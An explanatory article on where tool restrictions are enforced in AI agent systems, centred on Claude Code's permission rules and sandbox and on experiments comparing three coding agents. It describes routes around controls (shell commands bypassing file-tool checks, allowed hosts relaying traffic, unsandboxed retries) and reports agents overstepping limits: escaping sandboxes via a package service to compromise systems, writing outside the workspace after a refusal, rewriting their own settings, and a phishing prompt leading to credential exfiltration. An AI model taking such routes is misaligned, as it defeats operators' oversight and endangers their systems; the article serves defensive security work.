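# Where tool restrictions are enforced in AI agent systems: the agent interface, the tool wrapper, the operating environment and the target service

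## Four places to enforce a restriction

An AI agent is a language model that acts through software. The model itself only produces text. An agent program treats some of that text as requests to read a file, run a command, query a database or send a message, and returns the results so that the model can choose its next step. Each kind of request the model can make is a tool. People who deploy agents usually want to prevent some actions, such as changing the production database, reading private keys or messaging strangers. Such a limit is a tool restriction, and some piece of software has to enforce it.

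A restriction can be enforced in four places. The agent program can refuse the request, the code that translates the request for another system can refuse it, the operating system under the agent can block it, or the system that would carry out the action can reject it. The choice matters because an agent often has more than one way to do the same thing. A restriction may work perfectly on one of those ways and have no effect on another, and whoever set it may never notice, because in ordinary use the agent uses the one they had in mind.

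### The path of one tool call

Suppose an employee asks an office agent to send the quarterly figures to a colleague. As the University of Vermont's *Claude Code Permissions & Sandboxing* explains, a model requests a tool and the tool carries out the action, so the model never touches the machine directly. Here the request is a short piece of structured text with the name of a mail tool, a recipient, a subject and a body.

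A tool call first reaches the harness, the program around the model that offers it tools, applies permission rules and carries out its calls. Claude Code, a coding agent made by the AI company Anthropic, is a well-known harness. The harness's tool list, permission rules and approval prompts make up the agent interface, the first place to enforce a restriction, and take effect before a call runs. The order of the checks can matter. In Anthropic's toolkit for building agents, any hooks, which are small programs supplied by the operator, run first. The deny and ask rules come next, and they apply even if a hook has approved the call.

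A call that passes goes to the tool wrapper, the code between the harness and a service. The wrapper turns the tool call into a request to that service. Many wrappers are MCP servers, which offer tools to agents through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting them. In the Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), each tool has a name and a schema that lists the parameters it expects. For the mail tool, these would be the recipient, subject and body. The wrapper uses them to write a request in the form the mail system accepts.

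All of this happens in processes, and so does anything else the agent starts. The operating environment is the operating system, container or virtual machine in which the agent's processes run, with its file and network controls. One such control is a sandbox, which limits the files and network addresses a process can reach. Another is an egress allowlist, a list of the network destinations to which processes may send data. When the wrapper opens its connection to the mail system, the operating environment can let it through or refuse. (If the wrapper runs on a remote machine, the agent's own environment handles only the connection to the wrapper.)

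The last place is the target service, the system that performs the action. In this example it is the company's mail system, but it could also be a database or a cloud provider's API. The request arrives with a token, key or role, and the service looks up the credential scope, which is the set of actions and resources the credential permits. If the scope includes sending mail, the service sends the message.

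### What each place can see

A control "sees" information if that information is available to it when it allows or blocks an action. The four places differ a great deal in what their controls see.

At the agent interface, the harness has the tool's name and, because it holds the conversation, the user's request. An approver at this point can notice that the employee asked for a colleague but the call names a stranger. If the tool is a shell, which runs whatever command the model writes, the harness has the text of the command but little information about what the resulting programs do. *Permissions and sandboxing*, course slides from UT Austin, states that rules at this layer govern tool calls but not the processes those calls start.

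A wrapper works with typed arguments. The recipient's address arrives in its own field, so a check can compare it exactly instead of guessing where it appears in a long command. *If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary* (2026) builds on this with a connector that maps every call into typed principals, actions, resources, records and fields, and applies policy to those. A wrapper can also inspect content. *From Inference Routing to Agent Orchestration* (2026) gives the example of a request to open a ticket in Jira, an issue tracker, with a social security number in the text. The user is allowed to open tickets, so only inspecting the payload catches the problem.

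The wrapper usually has no access to the conversation. The Model Context Protocol requires each request to include metadata about the protocol version, the client program and its capabilities, but not the user's words. The wrapper also has no information about calls to other tools. The protocol still places the heavier duty on the wrapper's side. Its 2025 version requires servers to validate all inputs and implement access controls, but only recommends that clients ask the user to confirm sensitive operations (Model Context Protocol, 2025).

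The operating environment enforces restrictions on processes, files and network addresses. These restrictions apply broadly. In Claude Code's shell sandbox, according to Anthropic, the same limits bind every program that a command starts, however the command is written. But the operating environment has little information about what an action means. The sandbox's built-in proxy allows or blocks traffic by hostname without decrypting it, and the network filter in Docker's agent sandbox likewise restricts domains without inspecting content. Such a filter can detect that a process contacted the mail system, but not who the message was addressed to. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper from Google, several universities and other companies, compares this to web browsing, where an operating system can restrict which files a browser writes, but only the browser has the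 information to decide which cookies go to which site.

The target service can base its decision on the caller's identity, the resource requested and that resource's current state. It can check whether an address belongs to a current employee, or whether an administrator suspended the account five minutes ago. A wrapper would have to query the service for either fact. The service also receives every request for its own resources, whichever tool sends it. But the only identity it receives is the credential's. Agents commonly act on what *If Agents Were Angels* calls "borrowed authority", using a service credential that permits much more than the task requires. If the office agent uses the employee's own token, the mail system cannot distinguish the agent from the employee, so the agent can do anything the employee is allowed to do.

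### Instructions in the prompt

An operator can also write an instruction such as "do not email anyone outside the company" into the system prompt, the standing text that precedes every conversation. This influences the model but does not enforce a limit. Anthropic makes the same distinction for its own product, Claude Code, in which the program rather than the model enforces the permission rules. Text in a prompt or a project's instruction file affects what the model tries to do, but it doesn't change what the program allows.

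A restriction written in the prompt can fail partly because the model reads it alongside everything else in its input, which may include a web page or document with hostile text. A successful prompt injection (planted text that the model takes for an instruction) can undo the restriction. *If Agents Were Angels* objects that this approach relies on the same reasoner that interprets untrusted data to police itself. The restriction can also fail without an attacker. *NOMOS* (2026), which compiles written policies into checks on tool calls, describes a typical pattern in which the agent finishes the visible task but silently violates the policy on the way, and the tool executes the offending call.

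*Prompts Don't Protect* (Uppala, 2026) compares telling a model which tools are forbidden with hiding those tools from it. Three models were given 200 tasks in which a forbidden tool was the most relevant one. In one task, an agent with access rights for analytics receives a message from someone claiming to be the chief financial officer, who wants an urgent refund. When the models saw both permitted and forbidden tools and had no guidance, they chose a forbidden one in 48.5% to 68.5% of tasks. A system prompt that listed the permitted tools by name and prohibited all others cut the rate to 4.0% for Llama 3.1 8B, 11.5% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 37.0% for Qwen 2.5 7B. When a proxy between the agent and the tools left the forbidden ones off the list, the rate was zero for all three models.

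The percentages need some care because the models were small or older, the main test forced them to pick a tool when they might have declined, and every task was adversarial. A stronger model may well follow such a list more faithfully. The zero is more reliable, but it is more a result of the design than a finding, since a model cannot choose a tool from a list that does not contain it. The proxy also checks each call again on arrival, in case the model names a tool it was never offered. The zero applies only to calls that pass through the proxy, and the experiment did not test an agent that also had access to a shell and a payment credential.

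Instructions still help. For Llama, the list in the prompt cut forbidden choices from 66.0% to 4.0%, and fewer attempts mean fewer refusals and less wasted work. To find out what happens on the remaining attempts, an operator has to look at one of the four places.

### Complete mediation and the reference monitor

Computer security worked out what an enforced limit needs long before there were agents. Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, reported to the US Air Force on machines that people with different security clearances would have to share. The report assumed a malicious user who has legitimate access and can write programs, which is not a bad description of an agent under the influence of a prompt injection. Its answer was the reference monitor, a mechanism that validates every reference by a program to data, devices or other programs against a list of what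 the user may do. Anderson set three requirements:

- The mechanism must be tamper-proof: what it governs cannot alter it.
- Every reference must invoke it, without exception.
- It must be small enough for complete analysis and testing.

A contemporary example in the report shows how the requirements can conflict. On one Honeywell computer, hardware confined each user's program to its own region of memory, but this check was not always invoked, because it lapsed whenever the operating system acted on the program's behalf. If the operating system itself is counted as the monitor, then the monitor ran to between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions, far too many to verify. *Ring-0 by Default* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) concludes that rules in a prompt meet none of the three requirements.

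The most important requirement for agents is what Saltzer and Schroeder (1975), in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, called complete mediation: "Every access to every object must be checked for authority." They pictured a wall around each object, with a door in the wall and a guard at the door. People tend to configure the guard, but the guard is useful only if the wall blocks every other way in.

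Saltzer and Schroeder wrote that complete mediation requires a view of the whole system, including startup, recovery from failure and maintenance. It also requires a foolproof way to identify the source of each request, which a shared token defeats. They said designers should be suspicious of any scheme that remembers the result of an earlier check, as the "don't ask again" option on an approval prompt does. They also warned that focusing narrowly on protection mechanisms, especially ones that are logically impossible to defeat, can produce false confidence in the system as a whole.

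A route is one way for an agent to bring about a given effect, such as calling a dedicated tool or running a shell command. A route is unmediated if it does not pass through the control in question. In these terms, complete mediation means that no route to the effect is unmediated. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* similarly requires that all ways to perform an operation face a security check. The paper allows a reference monitor to span several enforcement points, such as a network proxy and a tool gateway, provided that together they cover every relevant action before it executes and nothing can bypass them.

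That proviso is hard to meet. The paper's example is an incident at OpenAI. Agents under internal training and evaluation, with some of the model's safeguards switched off, ran in sandboxes that restricted direct network connections. The sandboxes did permit a shared service for fetching software packages, which could make outbound requests on the agents' behalf. The agents used this service to reach the internet and went on to compromise systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The network control covered connections from the sandbox but not the package service's onward requests.

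Anderson's report contains an earlier form of the same caution. It argued that a secure query system was feasible even on the machines of 1972, provided users had only the query facilities and could not also do general programming. An agent meets that condition if it has only narrow, well-guarded tools, but no longer does once it is given a shell.

### An agent that must not email outsiders

In this example, the office agent from earlier must not send email to addresses outside the company. It has a mail tool, a shell and a browser. The mail tool's wrapper and the shell both run inside the operating environment, and the company's mail system also has a web page where people read and send mail. The table shows what a sensible rule at each place would cover.

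| Place and rule | Mail tool | Shell | Browser |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Agent interface:** refuse mail-tool calls with an outside recipient | Covered | Missed; the rule applies to a different tool | Missed, for the same reason |
| **Tool wrapper:** the mail tool's MCP server rejects outside recipients | Covered | Missed; the request does not pass through this wrapper | Missed, for the same reason |
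| **Operating environment:** an egress allowlist with the company's mail system and no other mail provider | Missed; the destination is allowed and the recipient is not visible | Partly covered: other providers are out of reach, the company's own system is not | The same as the shell if the browser runs inside the environment; otherwise missed |
| **Target service:** the company's mail system refuses outside recipients for the agent's account | Covered | Covered for the company's mail system, missed for any other | Covered for the company's mail system if the browser uses the agent's account; otherwise missed |

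No row covers all three routes. The top two rules are the easiest to write, and they would appear to work perfectly in a demonstration, because anyone testing them would ask the agent to email an outsider and the mail tool would refuse.

An operator could extend the interface rule so that a person approves every shell command and browser action. That person would then have to work out many times a day, from a line of code or a click on a page, whether a message will leave the company, and Anthropic warns in its documentation that people who approve repeatedly pay less attention to what they approve. Removing the shell and the browser is more reliable. With only the mail tool left, the wrapper's check covers every route in the example, but the agent can do much less.

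If the agent has to keep all three tools, the last two rows work well together. The mail system's rule covers any message sent through the company's own service, and the allowlist blocks other providers. (Docker's sandbox blocks connections other than web traffic by default, which would also stop a program in the shell from using the older mail protocols directly.) Together they come close to complete mediation if three conditions hold, and someone has to verify them. First, the browser must run inside the operating environment, which isn't always the case. According to Claude Code's documentation from May 2026, when the model controls the screen, it does so on the user's actual desktop, outside the sandbox. Second, the agent needs its own account, because a browser signed in as the employee presents the employee's identity. Third, no site on the allowlist can offer to send email for its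 visitors, because the agent could use it to get around the restriction, as with the package service in the OpenAI incident.

The list of routes also depends on how the operator words the effect. For example, sending company data through a form on a public website violates "no company data leaves the company" but not the similar-sounding "no email to outside addresses". The operator therefore has to state the effect first, without reference to any tool, and then check which routes to that effect pass through each control.

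## Claude Code: file rules and a shell sandbox

Claude Code runs on a developer's own machine, with the developer's files, shell and network connection, so it can usually achieve the same result in several ways. Anthropic built limits into two of the four places, with permission rules at the agent interface and an optional sandbox for shell commands in the operating environment. Even keeping the agent away from one password file can require both, and some ways of reaching the file bypass both.

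### Deny, ask, allow

A permission rule consists of a tool's name and, optionally, a pattern in parentheses that limits the rule to some of the tool's calls. A deny rule blocks matching calls, an ask rule makes the harness prompt the user, and an allow rule lets matching calls run without a prompt. According to Anthropic's documentation from late November 2026, the harness checks deny rules first, then ask rules, then allow rules, and applies the first one that matches.

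A deny rule overrides an allow rule, even a more specific one. For example, if one rule denies every command that starts Amazon's cloud client and another allows only the client's harmless command for listing stored files, the listing command stays blocked. This holds no matter who wrote the rules. If the administrator's, project's or user's settings deny something, the other settings can't allow it again.

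Under this order, a careless allow rule can't override a deny rule, but an operator also can't block a whole tool and then list exceptions. For that purpose, Claude Code has a separate mode in which the harness refuses every call that would otherwise prompt the user. Calls on the allow list and some read-only actions still run.

A deny rule with only a tool name removes the tool from the model's context, so the model can't call it. Uppala's proxy did the same by leaving forbidden tools off the list. If the rule also has a pattern, the model can still attempt any call to the tool, and the harness blocks the calls that match.

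A rule with a pattern therefore depends on how the harness matches it. For the shell, the harness matches the text of the command. It splits chained commands and checks each part, and it looks through some common wrappers that only start another program. But a program can be started in many ways, and the rule covers only those its text matches. Anthropic says that such a rule "isn't a security boundary around the program". Removing a whole tool avoids the matching problem but restricts only that tool. If an operator removes the web-fetching tool and leaves the shell, programs run in the shell can still reach the network.

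Deny rules apply in every permission mode, including the one that skips prompts. The exception involves mods, which are plugins that run their own code inside Claude Code. A mod can approve a call that a deny rule would block if the machine has no centrally managed settings and the session doesn't use a Team or Enterprise login. Anderson's first requirement was that the mechanism be tamper-proof, and here that depends partly on which plugins the user has installed.

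### Denying one secrets file

Many software projects keep database passwords and API keys in a file called `.env`. Suppose a developer adds `Read(./.env)` to the deny rules.

The built-in tool for reading files can no longer open it. The rule also blocks the tools for editing and writing files at that path, but not the notebook editor, which needs its own rule. Anthropic describes the rule's coverage of the built-in search tools as best-effort. The rule still applies if the agent requests a link to the file, because the harness checks both the requested path and the file it resolves to.

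The rule also applies to some shell commands. The harness checks the file names in common commands that display or edit files, as well as files that a command reads or writes through redirection. It misses commands whose text doesn't name the file, such as a search through the whole directory or a script that opens the file itself.

The rule also doesn't check reads made through an MCP server's own file-reading tool, because it covers Claude Code's built-in tools and the MCP tool has a different name. The developer can deny that tool by name, or deny every tool from that server, but has few finer options. Claude Code skips any rule for an MCP tool in a settings file if the rule has a pattern in parentheses. A deny rule supplied at startup can match one argument of the call, but the harness compares it with the literal text the model sent, so the rule may miss the same path written differently.

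When the sandbox is on, Claude Code's Read deny rules also cover shell commands. Anthropic explains that Claude Code merges the rules into the sandbox's configuration, and the operating system then denies those files to any process that a sandboxed command starts. However, the built-in reading tool can still open a path that the developer denies only in the sandbox settings, so it is better to write the restriction as a permission rule.

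| Route to the secrets file | Deny rule alone | Deny rule and shell sandbox | All of Claude Code in a container without the file |
|---|---|---|---|
| Built-in reading tool | Blocked by the harness | Blocked by the harness | The file is absent |
| Recognised shell command that names the file | Blocked by the harness | Blocked by the harness, with the operating system behind it | The file is absent |
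| Script or directory-wide search in the shell | Missed; the harness has only the command's text | Blocked by the operating system | The file is absent |
| File-reading tool of a local MCP server | Missed; the rule covers other tools | Missed; the server runs outside the sandbox | The file is absent if the server also runs in the container |

The method in the last column is the most thorough, but it may be impractical because the project's own tests often need the passwords in the file. A project may also still have a `.claudeignore` file, based on older advice, that lists what the agent should leave alone. This file has no effect in the current version of Claude Code.

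### How the sandbox works

The sandbox is off by default. On macOS it uses Seatbelt, the operating system's built-in sandboxing framework. On Linux it uses bubblewrap, a separate program that gives a process a restricted view of the file system. The sandbox isn't available on native Windows, where Claude Code runs commands without it. Child processes inherit the sandbox's restrictions, so a package's install script has the same restrictions as the build that runs it.

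The sandbox's defaults are much stricter for writing than for reading. A sandboxed command can write to the project directory, a temporary directory and any directories the user has added. Unless the developer changes the settings, it can read almost the whole computer, including files containing passwords and other credentials, because Claude Code has no built-in list of credential files to protect.

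The sandbox also blocks writes to some files inside the project, including Claude Code's settings and the files it loads hooks and MCP servers from. Otherwise, a sandboxed command could change the settings to give itself more permissions, or add a hook that would later run outside the sandbox.

Network traffic goes through a proxy that runs on the same machine but outside the sandbox. The proxy compares the requested hostname with lists of allowed and denied domains. On Linux, the sandboxed command runs in a separate network namespace with no outside connection of its own. On macOS, Seatbelt blocks all connections except the one to the proxy. Many programs use the proxy automatically, but most database drivers ignore it and fail to connect even when their host is on the allowed list. This is a nuisance for developers, but it makes the control much stronger because a program can't avoid the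 domain check by ignoring the proxy.

The list of allowed domains starts empty, and the permission mode determines how Claude Code handles hosts outside it. In Manual mode, where the user approves actions one by one, Claude Code prompts the user about each new host. In auto mode, a classifier reviews the hosts that a command needs. In the mode that skips permission prompts, Claude Code allows unlisted hosts. An operator who wants a fixed egress allowlist must turn on a stricter setting that blocks unlisted hosts in every mode.

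Even then, the proxy has only the hostname that the program supplies. Anthropic warns that a program could use an allowed hostname to reach a different host, and that allowing a broad domain such as github.com can let a program send data out of the sandbox. The proxy has no information about whose repository receives an upload.

When a command needs a credential, the sandbox can give it a placeholder instead of blocking the credential file. The proxy then inserts the real token into requests to approved hosts, so the command can use the credential without being able to read it. This requires an experimental setting that lets the proxy decrypt the traffic. On macOS, placeholders work for environment variables but not for files, which the sandbox blocks instead.

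### What stays outside the sandbox

The sandbox covers shell commands and the processes they start. Claude Code's own file and web tools run outside it, under the permission rules. Hooks, mods and local MCP servers also run outside it, with the user's full access. The May 2026 version of Anthropic's *Sandboxing* had a shorter list of exclusions, with only the built-in file tools and screen control. It stated elsewhere that the sandbox applied only to shell commands, but a reader who relied on the list could have assumed that the sandbox confined MCP servers too.

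Some shell commands can also run outside the sandbox. Docker doesn't work inside it, so developers who need Docker usually exempt some of its commands. When another command fails because of a sandbox restriction, the model may request a retry outside the sandbox. In Manual mode, the user normally has to approve the retry, but if an allow rule matches the command, it runs without a prompt. An allow rule written only to avoid prompts can therefore also exempt a command from the sandbox.

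By default, Claude Code also runs commands without the sandbox if the sandbox can't start, perhaps because a Linux package is missing. Administrators can make Claude Code refuse to start in that case, and can turn off the unsandboxed retry. Both settings matter to anyone relying on the sandbox as a boundary.

Anthropic's *Choose a sandbox environment* describes the shell sandbox alone as insufficient for fully unattended work. It recommends running the whole Claude Code process inside a container, a virtual machine or a standalone version of the same sandbox, so that the same limits apply to hooks, file tools and local MCP servers. An agent in a container can still damage a project directory that the operator has made writable, and it can send anything it can read to any destination the network rules permit.

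### Approval prompts and the classifier

Anthropic's first, simpler safeguard for Claude Code let the program read files but required it to ask the user before writing to them, running shell commands or using the network. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, from spring 2026, reports that users approved about 93% of these requests. By August the rate was 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

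A high approval rate doesn't prove that people have stopped reading. Most of the commands were probably harmless, and a careful reviewer would approve those too. Anthropic points out that users rejected 39% of Claude Code's plans, compared with 3% of its permission requests. This comparison is suggestive, but people may reject a plan because they dislike the design, not because they think it is unsafe.

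In a more direct study, commissioned by Anthropic, a research vendor had 1,053 paid testers work on coding tasks. In each session, it replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran. The testers caught 13.6% of these commands, with the rate falling from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. That is very low for commands meant to be obviously dangerous, though it may understate how careful people are with their own systems, since the testers weren't working on their own code and had less to lose than a developer at work.

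The sandbox is one of two ways Anthropic has tried to reduce the number of permission prompts. Anthropic says it cut them by 84%, because commands could run inside its boundary without approval. The figure measures how often users were interrupted and doesn't show that the sandbox is safe, since one with broad read access and a long list of allowed domains would also reduce prompts. Whether the prompts it removed were useful depends on what the sandbox allows.

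The other is auto mode, in which a second model, called a classifier, reviews actions in place of the user. As of November 2026, interactive sessions in the terminal and VS Code start in this mode on every plan. The classifier works from the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the original design, in which the classifier doesn't receive the agent's explanations, because they might lead it to a bad decision, or the output of tools, because it might contain hostile instructions. A fast first stage flags anything suspicious, and a slower second stage reasons about whatever was flagged.

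In March 2026 this classifier missed about 17% of 52 overeager actions taken from real sessions. In these actions, the agent was trying to help but did more than the user had authorised. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. The classifier also missed 5.7% of 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data out, and it wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary tool calls. The first stage alone would have missed only 6.6% of the overeager actions, but it would have blocked 8.5% of ordinary calls.

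Anthropic has strengthened the classifier since then. In the August study, it blocked 89% of the commands on which human testers scored 13.6%. This result doesn't replace the 17% miss rate for overeager commands, because clearly dangerous commands are easier to catch. In most of the misses Anthropic examined in March, the classifier identified the danger but treated something the user said as consent. For example, a user who asks an agent to clean up a pull request hasn't agreed to overwrite the branch's history.

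The classifier also doesn't review every action. Matching permission rules usually apply first, and ordinary file reads then go ahead without a classifier check. Auto mode explicitly permits reading a `.env` file by default, so a developer who wants to keep the agent out of that file still needs the deny rule.

### The phishing exercise

In February 2026, a researcher in an internal Anthropic exercise posed as a colleague and persuaded an employee to give Claude Code a prepared prompt. Most of the prompt looked like routine setup work, but one step told the agent to read a file of cloud credentials and send the contents to an outside address. Anthropic repeated the prompt 25 times, and the agent sent out the credentials in 24 of them. This shows that the one success with the employee wasn't a fluke, but a test of a single prompt doesn't give a general success rate for phishing.

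Anthropic argues that only the environment could have stopped this, by keeping the credentials file out of reach and blocking the outgoing request. Its defences in the model and the classifier are designed to catch actions that depart from what the user wants, but here the user gave the instruction. Anthropic adds that a human contractor with the same instructions would have done the same.

The argument is persuasive about defences that depend on the user's intent, but a little too strong as a claim about every classifier, because a classifier can also apply rules that the user's wishes don't override. By August 2026, Anthropic's classifier was designed never to approve sending code or secrets to outside parties. Such a rule might well catch the same prompt today, though it could still miss it.

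The sandbox's current defaults would not necessarily have stopped the attack either. They allow sandboxed commands to read credential files. The list of allowed domains is empty, but in Manual mode Claude Code would ask the user, who has just been deceived, whether to allow the outside address. To get the protection that Anthropic describes, an operator has to deny access to the credentials file and make the proxy refuse unlisted hosts without asking. A permission rule for the file would cover both the built-in reading tool and sandboxed commands. Neither limit would apply to an MCP server with file access.

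### What a person can judge

File and network limits can't fully replace approval, because they don't account for what the user intended. In one case from Anthropic's log of internal incidents, a user asked for a cleanup of old branches (parallel versions of a project's code), and the agent deleted branches on the shared server. The user may have meant only the copies on their own machine. A sandbox that allows ordinary uploads to that server would allow the deletion too, since both go to the same host. Sandboxed commands can also delete the project's entire working directory.

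A person who reads a permission prompt knows what they meant and can refuse. The classifier has to infer what the user meant from the conversation, and most of its misses occurred at this step. Anthropic concedes that auto mode is arguably a step backwards for someone who reviews every action carefully, and it still recommends personal review for high-stakes changes to production systems.

Approval also depends on the approver understanding the command. A developer can often tell what a shell command will do, but may not know what is in a script that the command runs. Anthropic decided that it couldn't expect users of Cowork, its product for general office work, to judge shell commands, so it relied on a virtual machine instead.

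The tester study suggests that prompts work better when there are few of them, although 17% at the start of a session is still a poor result. An operator can reserve prompts for actions where purpose matters most. For instance, an ask rule for uploading code still produces a prompt when auto mode is on or when sandboxed commands otherwise run without asking. The rule matches the command as the model writes it, so an upload written another way can avoid the prompt. The code-hosting service enforces protection on the shared branch however the upload command is written.

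## A test of where three coding agents enforce limits

Anthropic's documentation describes how Claude Code's limits are meant to work. In October 2026, Li and colleagues published experiments that tested how such limits work in practice in Claude Code and two similar command-line programs, OpenAI's Codex CLI and Google's Gemini CLI. They concluded that these programs enforce limits per tool, not per process.

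Per-tool enforcement puts the check in one tool's code, so another tool with the same effect doesn't run it. With per-process enforcement, the operating system applies the limit to a running program and everything it starts. The results support the conclusion for only some combinations of product and permission mode.

### How the experiments worked

Li and colleagues took 116 mechanisms from operating-systems textbooks and looked for the counterpart of each in coding agents. They based most of their verdicts on documentation and argument. They also ran experiments for 25 mechanisms, mainly where the documentation was unclear about whether code or only prompt text enforced a limit.

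Every run started in a fresh container with no route to the internet. The researchers pinned the versions (Claude Code 2.1.289, Codex CLI 0.160.0 and Gemini CLI 0.62.0) because an update could change the results. They ran each program without its interactive interface and tested three permission modes separately: the default, an "edits" mode that is more permissive about file changes, and a "bypass" mode that skips approval.

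In a scripted run, a script replaced the model and issued the program's own tool calls. This tests the harness alone, because the script attempts the action whether or not a model would. In a real-model run, a model received the task and decided how to do it. Each combination had five real-model runs. All three programs used the same model, gpt-6.1-sol, so Claude Code ran without a Claude model and Gemini CLI without a Gemini model. The real-model results therefore compare one model in three harnesses, which isn't how most customers use these products.

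The researchers judged each result from the state of the container, because a tool's report could be wrong. One tool printed "deleted" for a command the harness had refused. They also counted a block only after confirming that the agent had attempted the action. In an early check for leftover data, two agents had used a fetch tool that refused the test address, so no data arrived and the check passed without testing anything.

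### Writing a file outside the workspace

The first task was to write a marker file outside the workspace, the project directory where the agent normally works. The scripted runs used the file tool and the shell, sometimes with paths that led out of the workspace indirectly.

| Program | Default and edits modes | Bypass mode, file tool | Bypass mode, shell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Approval prompt | Wrote the file | Wrote the file |
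| Codex CLI | Kernel sandbox | Wrote the file | Wrote the file |
| Gemini CLI | File tool refused | File tool refused | Wrote the file |

Gemini CLI had the strictest file tool. It refused the write even in bypass mode, and it checked where links and indirect paths led before deciding. But the shell didn't run that check. The model wrote the file through the shell in all five real-model runs, and in four of them it did so after the file tool had refused.

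The task asked for the write, and when one tool returned an error, the model finished the job with another, much as a developer might when an editor can't save to a folder. This therefore doesn't show a model attacking a security control. For an operator, it is arguably more worrying than an attack, because the restriction failed even though the model was cooperative and there was no hostile text.

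In Codex CLI's default and edits modes, a sandbox in the kernel, the core of the operating system, enforced the limit. OpenAI's *Sandbox* explains that this sandbox covers both Codex's built-in file operations and the commands it starts, and that programs such as package managers and test runners inherit the same boundaries. The sandbox applies to each process, but users can remove it by choosing full access, which is probably equivalent to bypass mode in these experiments. They can also write rules that let particular commands run outside it.

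Claude Code's default and edits modes instead used an approval prompt, which no longer blocks the call once a person approves it. The researchers ran the program without its interactive interface, so the experiment shows that the write needed approval but not how often a person would have given it.

Li and colleagues summarise these results too broadly when they write that a shell removes the check in all three programs. In an appendix, they go further and write that none of the checks applies once the agent uses a shell command. According to their table of results, this is true only in bypass mode. Gemini CLI enforced the limit per tool, but Codex CLI enforced it per process until the user turned enforcement off.

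The difference affects what an operator needs to fix. In Gemini CLI, the shell could still write the file even if the path check were flawless. In Codex CLI, an operator would first check whether anyone has selected full access or exempted a command.

### Reaching an internal host

Each agent's task in the second experiment was to fetch a page from an internal host, a machine on a private network. Many organisations run services on such machines that accept any request from within the network, so an agent that can reach them may gain much more access than its operator expects.

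In the scripted runs, the built-in fetch tools of Claude Code and Gemini CLI checked the host before connecting. Codex CLI has no built-in fetch tool. A shell command reached the internal host under all three programs.

Li and colleagues' general finding that the shell has no egress policy doesn't describe Codex's documented default. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, the default sandbox keeps network access off unless the user enables it, and destination rules also apply to scripts and subprocesses. Li and colleagues don't state which permission mode they used for the network runs. If the documentation is accurate, Codex's shell had network access because the run used full access or a changed setting.

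The real-model runs gave a very different pattern from the scripted ones:

- With Codex CLI, the model reached the internal host in five of five runs.
- With Gemini CLI, it did so in one of five.
- With Claude Code, it made no attempt in any of the five runs.

Claude Code's shell let the scripted request through, as the other two programs' shells did, but the model didn't try that route. The result therefore doesn't show that Claude Code has the best network control of the three. Since all three programs used the same model, Li and colleagues suggest that the difference came from the system prompts, the available tools and the tools' descriptions. For example, Codex's model had only the shell for this task. The researchers didn't test these explanations separately.

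### Settings files and sub-agents

A restriction in a settings file is weak if the agent can rewrite the file. In bypass mode, all three agents changed their own settings. In edits mode, only Gemini CLI allowed this. Each combination of agent and mode gave the same result in all five runs.

Li and colleagues showed that the agents could write to the files, but didn't test whether the programs then adopted the new settings, so the experiment doesn't show an agent granting itself permissions. The weakness is still serious, because a program that reads its settings at the next start could pick up the change long after anyone was watching the session. OpenAI's *running codex safely* lists protected paths as part of what the Codex sandbox defines, along with where Codex can write and whether it can use the network. This is consistent with the finding that Codex's settings were safe until bypass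 mode was used.

The test also covered sub-agents, which the main agent starts to work on part of a task. There were 45 scripted runs across three programs and three modes, with five runs per combination. In every run, the sub-agent could write outside the workspace if and only if its parent could.

In this test, the sub-agent had the same authority as the main agent. An operator might use a sub-agent to read untrusted web pages so that hostile text can't misuse the main agent's powers. If the sub-agent has the same write access, hostile text that misleads it can do the same damage to files.

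The inheritance experiment compared only one effect under the three general modes. In their survey of the products, Li and colleagues describe Claude Code's sub-agents as having "independent permissions", based on Anthropic's documentation, but the experiment did not test whether a sub-agent that an operator has deliberately configured with fewer tools would stay within them.

Stopping a task in Claude Code showed a similar gap between the harness and the processes under it. The stop tool reported success and removed the task from its list, but the process kept running. Codex CLI stopped the right process, and Gemini CLI had no stop tool. An operator who stops an agent because it is doing something harmful would want to confirm that its processes have ended.

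### What five out of five can show

Repeating a scripted run adds little, because the harness handles the same call the same way each time if its version and settings are unchanged. A model's calls can vary between runs, so five runs are a small sample.

Li and colleagues use the Wilson interval to show how small. This interval contains every true rate *p* that is reasonably compatible with the observed rate. For 95% confidence, "reasonably compatible" means within 1.96 standard errors, where the standard error is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*) for *n* runs. If the action occurred in every run, the observed rate is 1, and the condition becomes:

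1 − *p* ≤ 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*)

Squaring both sides and dividing by 1 − *p* gives a simple lower bound:

*p* ≥ *n* / (*n* + 1.96²)

For five runs, the lower bound is 5 / 8.84, or about 57%. A model that wrote the file through the shell in only 57% of runs would still do so in all five about 6% of the time. Raising the lower bound to 95% would have required 73 runs, all with the same result.

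The same method gives a range of 0% to 43% for Claude Code's zero out of five network requests, and about 4% to 62% for Gemini CLI's one out of five. The two agents could therefore have the same underlying rate. The gap between Codex CLI and Claude Code is harder to attribute to chance.

More runs of the same task would narrow these ranges, but they wouldn't show what the model does with a different request, a different system prompt or hostile text in its input. The formula is also a poor fit for the 45 sub-agent runs. It would give a lower bound of 92%, but the runs were scripted and covered only nine different situations, so this figure would overstate the breadth of the evidence.

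In other experiments, the model's behaviour hid what the harness allowed. If a file changed after the agent had read it, Claude Code's own writing tool rejected an out-of-date write, but shell commands and the other programs' tools had no such check and could overwrite the newer content. The newer change still survived in all 99 valid runs with real models, because the model reread the file or only added to the end, so a test with real models alone would not have revealed the problem.

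Under all three programs, a process could read the environment variables of another process belonging to the same user, and these variables often contain API keys. When the researchers asked the model to read a secret stored this way, it printed the value in five of five runs with Codex CLI and four of five with Claude Code. With Gemini CLI, it masked the value every time. This masking is useful, but any program the agent ran could still read the secret.

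### Whether Claude Code's sandbox was on

Li and colleagues describe the containers, versions and permission modes in detail, but don't say whether they turned on Claude Code's optional sandbox. It was probably off, because that is the default and the scripted shell command wrote outside the workspace in bypass mode, which the sandbox would normally prevent. The Claude Code results are therefore best treated as a test of its permission prompts and tools without the shell sandbox.

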